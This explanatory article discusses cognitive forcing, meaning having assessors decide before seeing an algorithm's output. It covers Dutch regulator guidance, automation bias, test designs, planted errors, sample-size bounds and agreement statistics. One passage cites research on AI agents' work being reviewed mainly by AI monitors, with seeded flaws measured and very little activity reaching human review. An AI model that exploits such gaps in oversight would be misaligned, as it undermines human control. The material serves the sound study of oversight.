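# Cognitive forcing: having people decide before they see an algorithm's output, and what the comparison shows about human review

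## Why ask people to decide before they see the algorithm's output

Cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, is any step that makes a person think about a case before accepting an answer to it. When an algorithm prepares a decision and a human confirms it, cognitive forcing mainly means changing the order of work. The assessor, who decides the case or reviews the algorithm's result, records a decision before seeing the algorithm's output, which may be a score, label, recommendation or draft. With both answers on record, anyone can compare them.

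Suppose a benefits officer sees a fraud score before she opens each file. One household scores 87 out of 100. She reads that it has an irregular income and two recent changes of address, and she sends the case to the investigators, as the algorithm recommended. Over a month she handles 100 files this way and departs from the algorithm's recommendation in three. Her manager can't tell from this record whether she is really reviewing the cases. She may read every page and would have made the same decisions in the other 97 cases without the score. She may glance at the score and accept the recommendation. Or she may read every page conscientiously but look for the fraud that the score led her to expect, so that two changes of address she would otherwise have passed over look like concealment.

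The manager's figure of three in a hundred is the override rate, the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the output. The manager cannot use it to tell these officers apart, because they all saw the output before they formed a view. In this arrangement, called output-first review, nobody records what the officer would have decided on her own. Rubber-stamping, which means approving the output without really examining the case, leaves the same record as careful review of a good algorithm.

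Public bodies have run into this problem. In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the state secretary responsible for the tax administration, urging the administration to draw up a plan for its automated selection tools (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). In its response, the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, listed among the authority's concerns that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. An organisation may have conscientious assessors and still be unable to prove it. The Dutch news agency ANP reported on the authority's sample of debt collection firms in *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*. The authority saw a real chance that some firms were taking fully automated, and therefore prohibited, decisions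 without being aware of it.

### How an output pulls on the person reviewing it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even against one's own evidence. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on human review from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of an algorithm that treats an amount as a sign of fraud because a misplaced comma has made it exceptionally high. A human assessor would quickly recognise the typing error. An officer with automation bias notices the comma but sends the case on anyway, assuming that the system must have flagged it for a good reason.

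The bias can also lead a reviewer to miss problems the algorithm didn't flag. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) collects comments on the draft. Respondents distinguished errors of commission, such as the officer pursuing the misplaced comma, from errors of omission, such as her skimming past a forged payslip because the score was low. They also described selective automation bias, in which an assessor follows the algorithm for one group of people and relies on her own insight for another. An officer who does this could still have an ordinary override rate overall.

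Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first answer one sees. It doesn't depend on trust in machines, since a colleague's guess can have the same effect. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a person whom the system marks as a "potential fraudster" before the assessor has read anything else. It also cites research by Green and Chen, who found that assessors were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score with it. The authority notes that people latch on to a reference point whatever it is, so an officer who has learned to distrust the algorithm may still start from its score of 87 and adjust downwards.

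The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, means giving an algorithm too little credit even when one knows it is more accurate. According to the authority, it is common when algorithms are used to make decisions about people, for instance on their visa or loan applications. A loan officer may know that the credit model has a better record than she does and still reject its recommendation because she thinks a machine should not judge applicants. Her override rate will be high however closely she reads the files, so a manager cannot treat frequent overrides as proof of careful review.

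An unaided decision, which the officer records before seeing the output, avoids most of these problems because she cannot defer to a score she has not seen, start from it, or react against it. But an officer who has worked with the algorithm for years may be able to guess its answer from the file and record that guess. She may also anchor on her own first answer and keep it even when the output gives her good reason to change it.

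### From the emergency department to decision support

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry set out the medical idea in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in the emergency department and are highly preventable. He proposed metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, so that a clinician who knows where her reasoning tends to fail can develop a strategy to stop the error before it reaches the patient. For instance, a doctor who knows that people stop searching once they have found something might make it a rule to look for a second fracture whenever she finds a first.

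A strategy of that kind depends on the doctor remembering to use it, whereas a forcing function builds the step into the procedure at the moment of decision. Examples include checklists, requirements to explicitly rule out an alternative, and diagnostic time-outs, in which the clinician pauses to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such devices to both aviation and medicine.

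Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought the term into the design of AI decision support in *To Trust or to Think*. They were concerned with overreliance, which means following the output when it is wrong, and they used "cognitive forcing functions" for interventions that prompt thinking at the time of the decision. Their examples include having the person decide before seeing the recommendation, delaying the recommendation, and letting the person choose whether and when to see it.

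Researchers still use the term this broadly. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in conversations with AI systems, counts both withholding information and committing to a judgement first as cognitive forcing. The 2026 comparison of execution plans applies the idea to writing with AI help, where there may be no single right answer to commit to. A finding that "cognitive forcing works" may therefore be about a delay or a button, so a reader has to check what was tested before applying it to decision-first review. In that kind of review, the assessor records an unaided decision, then sees the output and may revise the decision.

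### The two-process account of thinking

All these devices rest on dual process theory, a psychological theory of how people reason, which Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) applied to diagnosis in *Cognitive debiasing 1*. In the usual version, described by Ginsburg (2025) in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, people think either in a fast, intuitive, low-effort way, called System 1, or in a slow, analytical, high-effort way, called System 2. Fast thinking is indispensable in an emergency department, but according to the theory it is also the source of most of the biases that lead to error. A forcing step is meant to interrupt fast thinking long enough to bring in slow thinking.

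Buçinca and colleagues used the theory to explain why people go along with bad recommendations. They proposed that people form a rule of thumb about how good the system is overall and apply it case after case, rather than making the effort to study the explanation beside each recommendation. Designers of decision support had hoped that these explanations would help users spot faulty recommendations, but that assumes users study them. Some studies suggest that users take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, in which case it increases their trust whatever its content.

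Effort seems to be a large part of why people rely too much on an algorithm's output. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. The benefits officer faces the same choice. With the score on her screen, she can agree with one click, while forming an independent view of the household takes perhaps twenty minutes with the file. Without the score, she can't simply agree and has to form her own view from the file.

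*Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* recounts that proponents of the theory themselves criticised the simple picture of two systems and now prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. A Type 1 process is one that runs automatically when a person meets the relevant cue, without drawing on working memory. It may still follow rules that long practice has made implicit. An officer with twenty years of experience may reach a sound unaided decision in a minute, so speed alone doesn't show that she decided poorly.

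Slow thought does not guarantee a good answer either. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports a study in which students thought aloud during simulated cases. Their statements showed signs of bias in 4.2% of Type 1 (fast, intuitive) reasoning and 3.0% of Type 2 (slow, deliberate) reasoning, a small difference in the direction the theory predicts. The kinds of bias also differed by task. Students tended to settle on an answer too early while gathering cues, and to rely on stereotypes and easily remembered examples while weighing hypotheses. It is therefore too much to expect that deciding first will work by switching people to a less biased mode of reasoning, especially since they can record a hasty unaided decision as easily as a considered one.

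### Forcing as a remedy and forcing as a test

Asking assessors to decide before they see the algorithm's output can be a remedy, meant to improve decisions, or a test, meant to show whether assessors have room for judgement and use it. Room for judgement is the extent to which the case, the rules and the process let an assessor reach a different decision from the algorithm. The two purposes are easy to confuse because both involve the same step, but evidence about one often has no bearing on the other.

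The medical evidence for cognitive forcing is mixed. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a checklist called SLOW, whose letters prompted medical students and doctors to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. Participants worked through ten online cases written to trigger particular biases. Those with the checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, and those without it solved 3.1. The trial had only 76 of the 168 participants the researchers had calculated they needed, and it could not rule out a small benefit. The confidence interval ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, which leaves little room for a large one.

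The checklist may not have slowed anyone down. The two groups took similar times, averaging 1,472 and 1,359 seconds, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether some participants had clicked through the prompts. Yet doctors and students who reasoned aloud in separate interviews responded well to the tool, and it seemed to make them more thoughtful. An assessor's feeling that a forcing step helps her is therefore weak evidence that it does.

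Other trials have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. It also reports that Sherbino found no such gain when medical students learned forcing strategies. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) give one reason to keep expectations modest, which is that many of the obstacles to changing how a clinician thinks are themselves biases.

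Results with AI systems vary too. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, but *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a trade-off in which the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

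None of these results counts against the test, because an output that the assessor has not yet seen cannot have shaped her decision. That holds whether or not the two-process account is correct. The test can also succeed without improving any decisions. Suppose the benefits officer, working unaided on 40 files, reaches the algorithm's answer in 28 and a different one in 12. Her manager has learned that the files allow more than one answer and that she does not always reach the algorithm's. Judging whether she was right to differ in those 12 would require an independently established answer for each file.

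As a remedy, asking people to decide first has to be applied to every case where the organisation wants the benefit, and it takes time and irritates staff each time. As a test, it needs only a sample of cases, but it leaves the ordinary process unchanged. An officer who judges 40 files well on her own during a test may go back to clicking on the red number the next morning.

### What the Dutch authority proposed

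The March 2025 draft from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, contains both uses. To counter inattention, the authority suggests regularly giving assessors a decision to make without the algorithm, so that the work doesn't become routine. The chapter on the human side of review adds that an organisation can test whether assessors have enough room for discretion. It can have an assessor make several decisions before the algorithm decides or provides input, and then compare those decisions with the algorithm's output. The authority calls this process cognitive forcing.

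The authority uses "discretion" to mean roughly what a person brings to a case that an algorithm does not. The Dutch text has *menselijk inzicht*, human insight, and the draft mentions empathy, conscience and experience among the attempts to define it. The authority concedes that it is hard to define and that people also bring biases an algorithm may lack. With the comparison, we can look for the effects of human insight without first defining it. If an assessor's unaided decisions sometimes differ from the output, something other than the output is producing them, though it could be prejudice or fatigue as easily as insight.

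Two of the draft's examples show why an organisation should also follow what happens after a disagreement. In one, a monitoring algorithm alerts a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert is attached to the wrong person, but no one has told him how to change anything in the system, so he can't act on his judgement. In the other, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then doubts herself because an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. She may have the authority to overrule the score and still not use it. In both cases, an unaided decision would differ from the output, but the final decision might not. Comparing unaided decisions with the output would reveal the disagreement, but the organisation would also have to look at the final decision to learn why the disagreement disappeared.

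Interest in such checks extends beyond the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in its guidance (EDPS, 2025) that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human's presence to deflect accountability. The warning matters partly because EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing.

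The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, but it is unclear whether the passage on cognitive forcing survived the revision. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final text, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), does not mention it. Neither does the authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), or the Dutch government's notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). All three are short, so the omission is weak evidence that the passage was cut, and the authority's summary of the consultation records no objection to it. It is safer to credit the wording to the March draft. Digital Policy Alert lists override rates among the measures that organisations should monitor under the final guidance, but an override rate alone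 does not solve the problem facing the benefits officer's manager.

The authority's draft describes the test in three sentences. It calls for "several" cases but doesn't specify how many, how to choose them or how much disagreement would count as enough room. An organisation that wants to run the test has to decide these points itself.

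## Setting up the test: cases, assessors and the order of steps

For the benefits office, the test has six steps.

1. Choose the cases. The manager draws them at random from the files the office normally handles and decides in advance how many there will be.
2. Hide the output. The algorithm scores each file as usual, but the officer can't see the score. The manager writes down which scores count as a recommendation to investigate.
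3. Record the unaided decision. The officer reads the file and chooses "investigate" or "don't investigate". She adds her confidence, from 0 to 100, and a reason that refers to something in the file.
4. Lock the decision. The system stores it with the time, and from then on nobody can edit it.
5. Reveal the output, with any explanation that normally comes with it.
6. Record the final decision. The officer may keep her answer or change it, and she gives a reason either way.

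The manager has to fix the cut-off before the test because a score of 72 agrees with "investigate" if the cut-off is 70 and disagrees with it if the cut-off is 80. Locking the officer's first entry matters even when she is honest, because after seeing a score of 87 she may sincerely remember having doubts about the household all along. If the entry were still editable, she could change it to match the score, and the record would no longer show that they had disagreed.

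Her confidence and reasons help the manager interpret a change of mind. If she was only 55% sure of her first answer, changing it is ordinary caution, but a change from an answer she was 95% sure of needs explaining. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, suggests tracking the proportion of decisions that have a judgement recorded before the machine's recommendation. If officers skip the first entry on difficult files, the comparison covers only the easy ones.

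Random selection matters because people who choose their own cases will pick interesting ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded student tests. The participants wanted to focus on tests with zero or full points and on unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. That is a sensible way to look for errors, but the disagreement rate from such a batch would not represent an average week. The EDPS, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An office can oversample those cases and still estimate its overall rate if it records each file's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

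The officer should have all the information she would normally have, even if the algorithm lacks some of it. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, when the assessor can see that he had a dentist's appointment. The manager should record when a disagreement comes from an extra fact like this, because an officer who disagrees on the same facts is exercising a different kind of judgement.

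### Four designs

An organisation can shorten the procedure by stopping after the unaided decisions, or extend it by adding a comparison group or planting errors in the output.

| Design | What the assessor does | What the organisation can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided batch | Decides a set of cases and never sees the output | How often her own judgement differs from the output | Whether she would keep to it after seeing the output |
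| Decision-first review | Decides, sees the output, then decides again | How often she gives up her own answer | How she behaves when the output comes first |
| Random assignment to either order | Reviews some cases decision-first and comparable cases output-first | Whether the procedure changes her final decisions | Whether the changes are improvements |
| Planted errors, in either order | Reviews cases in which some outputs are known to be wrong | How often she catches errors of that kind | How she handles errors nobody thought to plant |

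An unaided batch comes closest to what the Dutch authority described, and it is easy to run because the office can use closed files and doesn't have to change its software. Suppose the officer differs from the output in 12 of 40 such files, or 30%, while her override rate in ordinary work is 3%. Seeing the score may make her abandon nine disagreements out of ten, but the 40 files may also have been harder than her usual ones, or she may have read them more closely because she knew someone would check.

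Decision-first review avoids differences between files because both decisions concern the same household, but it introduces a distortion of its own. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), point out that people who decide first interpret the output starting from their own prediction. They also have to make sense, after the fact, of an analysis they took no part in. An officer who keeps her own answer in 10 of 12 disagreements during the test might defer to the score far more often on a normal day, when she sees it before forming an answer.

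To learn how the order affects decisions, the office needs to run both orders side by side. For each incoming file, a computer randomly chooses whether the officer makes a first decision before seeing the score or sees the score from the start. The two groups of files should then differ only by chance, so if the final decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the office can attribute the difference to the procedure. Randomizing separately for each officer prevents the strictest one from handling most of the files in one group. Making a first decision also takes extra time and effort, so a difference doesn't prove that the order alone was responsible.

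Habits can also carry over from one order to the other. An officer who forms her own view in the morning may keep doing so in the afternoon, when she sees the score first, which would make the two orders look more alike than they are. The office can limit this by switching orders weekly instead of file by file, or by assigning each officer to a single order, but then it needs more weeks or more officers.

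Random assignment would help explain an audit finding about VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the algorithm, or its recommendations may have been good. Suppose some officers were randomly assigned to decide before seeing the recommendation. If they also ended up following 95% of recommendations, seeing the recommendation early would be an unlikely explanation for the high figure. If they followed only 80%, seeing it early would explain a good part of the figure, but we still wouldn't know whether the officers who decided first were rejecting bad recommendations or good ones.

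Planted errors can settle that, at least for the cases that contain them. The organisation takes cases with an independently established reference answer and replaces some correct outputs with wrong ones. This works particularly well in decision-first review. Suppose the officer correctly decides against an investigation, sees a planted score of 90, and changes her answer. She evidently knew enough to get the case right, so the score probably caused her error. In output-first review, the same error could mean that she deferred to the score or that she would have made it anyway.

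Some planted errors should make the score too high and others too low, and the office should leave most outputs correct. Otherwise an officer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The errors also need to resemble real ones. The Dutch authority mentions an algorithm that draws the wrong conclusion from an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. A high score on such a file would be a fair test of whether the officer checks why the field is empty.

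*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes tests of this sort as an alternative to checklists under the EU's AI Act. Oversight staff would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the decisions that should be overridden. The paper cautions that this takes substantial expertise in running user studies. A small benefits office may not have that expertise, and a well-run unaided batch would then be more useful than a badly run experiment.

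An organisation also has to decide where in the process to plant an error. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on AI companies leaving the review of AI agents' work to other AI systems, proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Reviewers can't catch a flaw that never reaches them, and the paper puts the share of agent activity reaching dedicated human safety review below 0.01%. Similarly, a wrongly low fraud score may keep a file out of the benefits officer's queue altogether. A manager who wants to test the whole process should therefore plant the error before the algorithm sorts the files, because planting it in a file already on the officer's desk tests only the officer.

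### When the output isn't really hidden

Removing the score from the screen often doesn't hide the algorithm's recommendation. In many offices the algorithm selects the files, so the officer receives only households that scored above the cut-off and knows the recommendation before she reads each file. She also can't disagree with a low score by finding fraud in that household, because she never sees those files.

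To fix this, the queue should also include cases the algorithm did not select. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding such people at random so that assessors cannot blindly trust the selection. If only 5 of 60 files are unflagged, an officer who assumes that every file has a flag will be right 92% of the time, so the flag is hardly hidden. If 30 of the 60 are unflagged, a file's being in the queue gives her no clue. The manager should tell her that the queue is mixed but not in what proportion, and should report the results for flagged and unflagged files separately, because a half-and-half mix is very different from her ordinary work.

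The added households would not otherwise have come under scrutiny. The Dutch authority warns that even a request for more information can affect someone significantly, so the officer should assess these households from the file alone, and nobody should contact them just to complete the test.

A colour or a position in a list can also reveal the score. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a recruiting manager who sees each candidate's answers together with a red, amber or green rating. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions. If an employer tested this manager by deleting the numerical scores but left the colours, the manager's decisions would still not be unaided.

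The organisation therefore has to remove everything that depends on the output, including priority labels, highlighted fields, pre-filled text and shorter deadlines for urgent files. It should also shuffle the queue, because a queue sorted by risk reveals how the algorithm ranked the cases. Alphabetical order would hide the ranking but could introduce another bias. The Dutch authority notes that when an office sorts people by location, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

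Designers can check for leaks by blanking out the contents of 40 files, half of them flagged, and asking a colleague to guess from the rest of the screen which ones the algorithm flagged. Guessing would give about 20 right answers on average, and 26 or more only about 4% of the time. A colleague who scores that high has probably found a clue that the designers missed.

An experienced officer who has learned to predict the model is harder to deal with. The manager can test how well she predicts it by asking her to guess the output after she has locked her own decision but before she sees the score. If she guesses correctly in 38 of 40 files and her own decision matches her guess in all 40, the test can't distinguish her judgement from a good memory of how the algorithm behaves. If she often decides against what she expects the algorithm to recommend, she is departing from it knowingly. The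 manager should save this question for the last batch, because it encourages her to think about the algorithm while reading the next file.

The best fix is to include assessors who have never worked with the algorithm, such as new staff or officers from an office that doesn't use it. Testing soon after the algorithm is updated can also help, because experienced officers will be less accurate at predicting its output. Neither method fully shows what an experienced officer would have thought if she had never used the algorithm. If the algorithm only applies a published rule, such as an income limit, anyone who knows the rule can predict the output. The manager should leave out cases that the rule settles, or report them separately.

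An officer reviewing closed files may also remember the case or find the old score in her notes. Using files from another office avoids this.

### Assessors under test

People behave differently when they know someone is watching, and the effect could go in either direction. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly. It cites Poland's public employment services, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change. Staff rarely went against the system's classifications because they feared punishment for errors. A benefits officer who suspects that her manager will count each disagreement as a mistake has the same reason to go along with the algorithm.

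She may also suspect that the manager wants evidence of independent thinking, and try to provide it. Or she may work harder than usual. At first, most participants in the grading workshops treated oversight as a grading task and set out to mark every test themselves before comparing their marks with the AI's. They were conscientious, but they had no backlog to clear. The same people might approve a stack of tests at a glance on a busy Friday.

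Working times can help show whether the officer is making a special effort during the test. If she spends 20 minutes on each test file and 2 minutes on an ordinary one, the manager has learned what she can do in 20 minutes and should be cautious about drawing conclusions about her normal work. No single length is right for every review, so the useful comparison is with her own time on similar ordinary files.

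Careless first answers cause the opposite problem. Since the officer can revise her decision later, she may click anything to get to the algorithm's output. Suppose she enters "investigate" for every file in a queue of 40, of which the algorithm has flagged half. Her first answers will differ from the output in 20 cases, a rate of 50%, even though she hasn't read any of the files. If she then accepts all 20 recommendations, the record will look like that of a careful officer who often changed her mind after seeing the output.

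The manager can usually see this from the times and reasons. Nobody can assess a household in less time than it takes to open the documents, and a reason such as "no particular concerns" would fit any file. The manager should look for reasons that repeat word for word, confidence that never moves from 50, and a detailed explanation that appears only after the officer has seen the algorithm's output. A quick answer alone doesn't prove that the officer skipped the file, and a specific reason, such as "both moves follow a documented eviction", is good evidence that the officer read it.

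The system could also withhold the output in a random share of cases, making the unaided decision final. Because officers would not know in advance which cases these were, they would have a reason to take every first answer seriously. The organisation would need to accept the quality of those unaided decisions or have a second officer check them before they take effect.

The office can make the test feel less like a special event by spreading it over ordinary work. It could, for instance, hide the score on one file in twenty for several months. It should tell staff about the test and how it will use the results, but keep the timing unpredictable. The Dutch authority argues that assessors should be free to overrule an algorithm without being punished for a mistake. If the office uses the test to rank or discipline individuals, assessors will probably give the kind of cautious answers the Polish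 staff learned to give.

### Planting errors in live cases

Regulators have accepted the idea of planted errors. The Dutch authority suggests recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organisation plants misleading data or outputs and checks whether assessors detect them, and the ICO lists a similar exercise among its options. Airport security has a familiar precedent in Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. The system inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

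The airport comparison makes planting false scores look safer than it is. A fictional threat exists only in the image, and the screener learns at once that it was a test, so her mistake need not affect any passenger. An officer who believes a planted fraud score may open an investigation into a real family that never agreed to take part. A wrongly low score can also do harm. In a hospital, it might delay treatment for someone who needs it.

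Tests of decisions about people should therefore default to closed or invented files that look like live ones and sit in the ordinary queue. The officer faces the same task, and a failure harms nobody outside the office. The test loses some realism, since staff may recognise an invented household because nobody ever telephones about it. An organisation that wants to plant errors in live cases should have to explain why the lost realism matters so much.

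If it does go ahead, it should alter only the displayed output and never the person's data, because a false income figure could spread to other systems and outlast the test. A second person who knows the output was planted must hold every affected decision until the officer has seen the true output and reconsidered, since a review at the end of the month would be too late. The delay must be harmless, which rules out urgent cases. The organisation should also keep a record so that it can find and undo any decision that slips through.

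Planted errors also change how closely people check. Operators become less vigilant when errors are rare, which is why airports use fictional threats. If an office plants a mistake in every fifth file, its officers will soon become suspicious and catch a larger share of mistakes than they would in a normal month. Planting one in every hundred files keeps their behaviour closer to normal, but the test then needs 3,000 files to include 30 planted errors.

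### How many cases, and how many assessors

The Dutch draft asks for "several" decisions. Suppose an officer decides 10 cases and agrees with the output every time. How often might she disagree in the long run? If her true disagreement rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no disagreement in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, found by setting this chance equal to 0.05:

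*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 cases, this gives about 26%, so an officer who would disagree with the algorithm in a quarter of all files could finish the test without disagreeing once. The table also gives the chance that an officer whose true disagreement rate is 10% would show no disagreement.

| Cases, all in agreement | True rate could be as high as | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% |
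|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 1% | practically zero |

For more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound. Ten cases are enough to detect a large effect. An officer who disagrees half the time has a 0.1% chance of showing no disagreement in 10 cases, so seeing none would rule out a rate that high. But 10 cases can't distinguish an officer who never departs from the algorithm from one who does so in one file in ten, and that difference could affect hundreds of households a year.

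The same formula applies to planted errors. An officer who catches all 10 may still miss up to 26% of similar errors. The formula also applies to changes of mind, but there the sample size is the number of disagreements with the algorithm, not the number of cases. If 40 files produce 12 disagreements and the officer keeps her own answer in all 12, she might still switch to the algorithm's answer in up to 22% of disagreements.

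Comparing the two orders takes more cases. Suppose the office expects an override rate of 3% when the score comes first and 10% when the officer decides first. It needs roughly 190 files in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. This standard approximation assumes that each decision is independent of the others.

Decisions by the same officer are not independent evidence about the office. If she is unusually deferential, she brings that trait to every file, so the manager learns almost nothing about her colleagues from her 400th decision. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per officer and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much decisions by the same officer resemble each other. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the equivalent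 number of independent decisions.

If ρ is 0.1 and 40 officers make 10 decisions each, the design effect is 1.9 and the 400 decisions are worth about 210 independent ones. If 10 officers make 40 each, they are worth about 82. If one officer makes all 400, they are worth about 10. Even that is generous, because the office cannot estimate ρ from a single officer and must use an estimate from elsewhere.

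Giving every officer the same files creates a similar problem. Ten officers who each judge the same 40 files make 400 decisions, but one ambiguous file can produce ten disagreements. Shared files are useful for comparing officers, while separate random files cover more of the office's work. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a small common set and draw the remaining files separately for each officer.

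## Calculating the comparison, with a worked example

Suppose the benefits office tested decision-first review on 400 files. For each file it recorded the officer's unaided decision, the algorithm's recommendation and the officer's final decision, each either "investigate" or "don't investigate". The algorithm flagged 120 households for investigation. The officers, working unaided, flagged 100, including 60 that the algorithm also flagged. These invented figures give the following table.

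| | Algorithm flags | Algorithm doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers flag | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Officers don't flag | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

### Disagreement before the officers see the output

The unaided disagreement rate is the share of files in which the officer's first decision differs from the output:

unaided disagreement rate = files where first decision and output differ / all files = (60 + 40) / 400 = 25%

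In 60 files only the algorithm flagged the household for investigation, and in 40 only the officer did. The algorithm flagged 20 more households overall, so at least 20 disagreements would remain even if the officers flagged only households that the algorithm also flagged. Part of the 25% disagreement may therefore come from where the office has set the cut-off, rather than from different views about which households look suspicious.

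It's hard to judge whether 25% is a lot without knowing how often the two would agree by luck. If the officers drew their 100 files by lot and the algorithm drew its 120 the same way, both would flag a file 7.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.30) and both would pass it 52.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.70). They would agree on 60% of files without anyone having read one. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far the real agreement exceeds this level:

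kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means the officers and the algorithm agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Kappa is most useful when flags are rare, because raw agreement can then be high by chance. If the officers and the algorithm each flag 20 of 400 files and have only one flagged file in common, they agree on 362 files, or 90.5%. Two random draws of 20 files would produce the same agreement on average, so kappa is 0.

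Kappa shouldn't replace the table, though. In the main example, it couldn't exceed 0.875 because the 20 extra flags make some disagreement unavoidable. It also doesn't show whether the algorithm or the officers are stricter.

### How much disagreement remains after the reveal

When the officers saw the output, they adopted the algorithm's recommendation in 75 of the 100 disagreements and kept their own answer in the other 25. They changed none of the 300 answers that already matched.

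switch rate = disagreements in which the officer adopts the output / all disagreements = 75 / 100 = 75%

override rate = files where the final decision differs from the output / all files = 25 / 400 = 6.25%

As long as nobody changes an answer that already matched, the three rates are linked:

override rate = unaided disagreement rate × (1 − switch rate) = 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%

The manager would see the same override rate if the officers had disagreed in 12.5% of files and switched in half of them, or disagreed in 6.25% and never switched.

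Real data will probably include a few files in which the officer's first decision matched the algorithm's but she then changed her mind, perhaps because the explanation on the screen made no sense. These files count towards the override rate but not the switch rate, and the office should list them separately.

Researchers often report the same quantities under other names. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Eight reported the "agreement fraction" (93.75% here), which is 100% minus the override rate, and eight reported the "switch fraction", which is the switch rate. The review points out that neither measure accounts for who was right, so officers who switch in 75 of 100 disagreements could be correcting 75 mistakes or making 75 new ones.

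### Adding the right answers

The office now obtains a reference answer for every file. When the two sides disagree in a yes/no case, exactly one of them is right. The algorithm was right in 60 of the disagreements and the officers in 40. (The table shows the same split by coincidence, but it groups the disagreements differently. Some of the algorithm's 60 right answers were recommendations to leave a household alone.) The officers switched in 50 of the 60 files where the algorithm was right, and in 25 of the 40 where they had been right.

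*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for this situation, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), though "correct switching" and "correct retention" are easier to remember.

correct switching = switches to a right output / disagreements in which the output is right = 50 / 60 = 83.3%

correct retention = right answers kept against a wrong output / disagreements in which the output is wrong = 15 / 40 = 37.5%

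Both measures leave out the 300 files on which the officers and the algorithm agreed from the start. If an officer gives the same answer before and after seeing a matching output, nobody can tell whether she relied on the algorithm or on her own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes cases of initial agreement.

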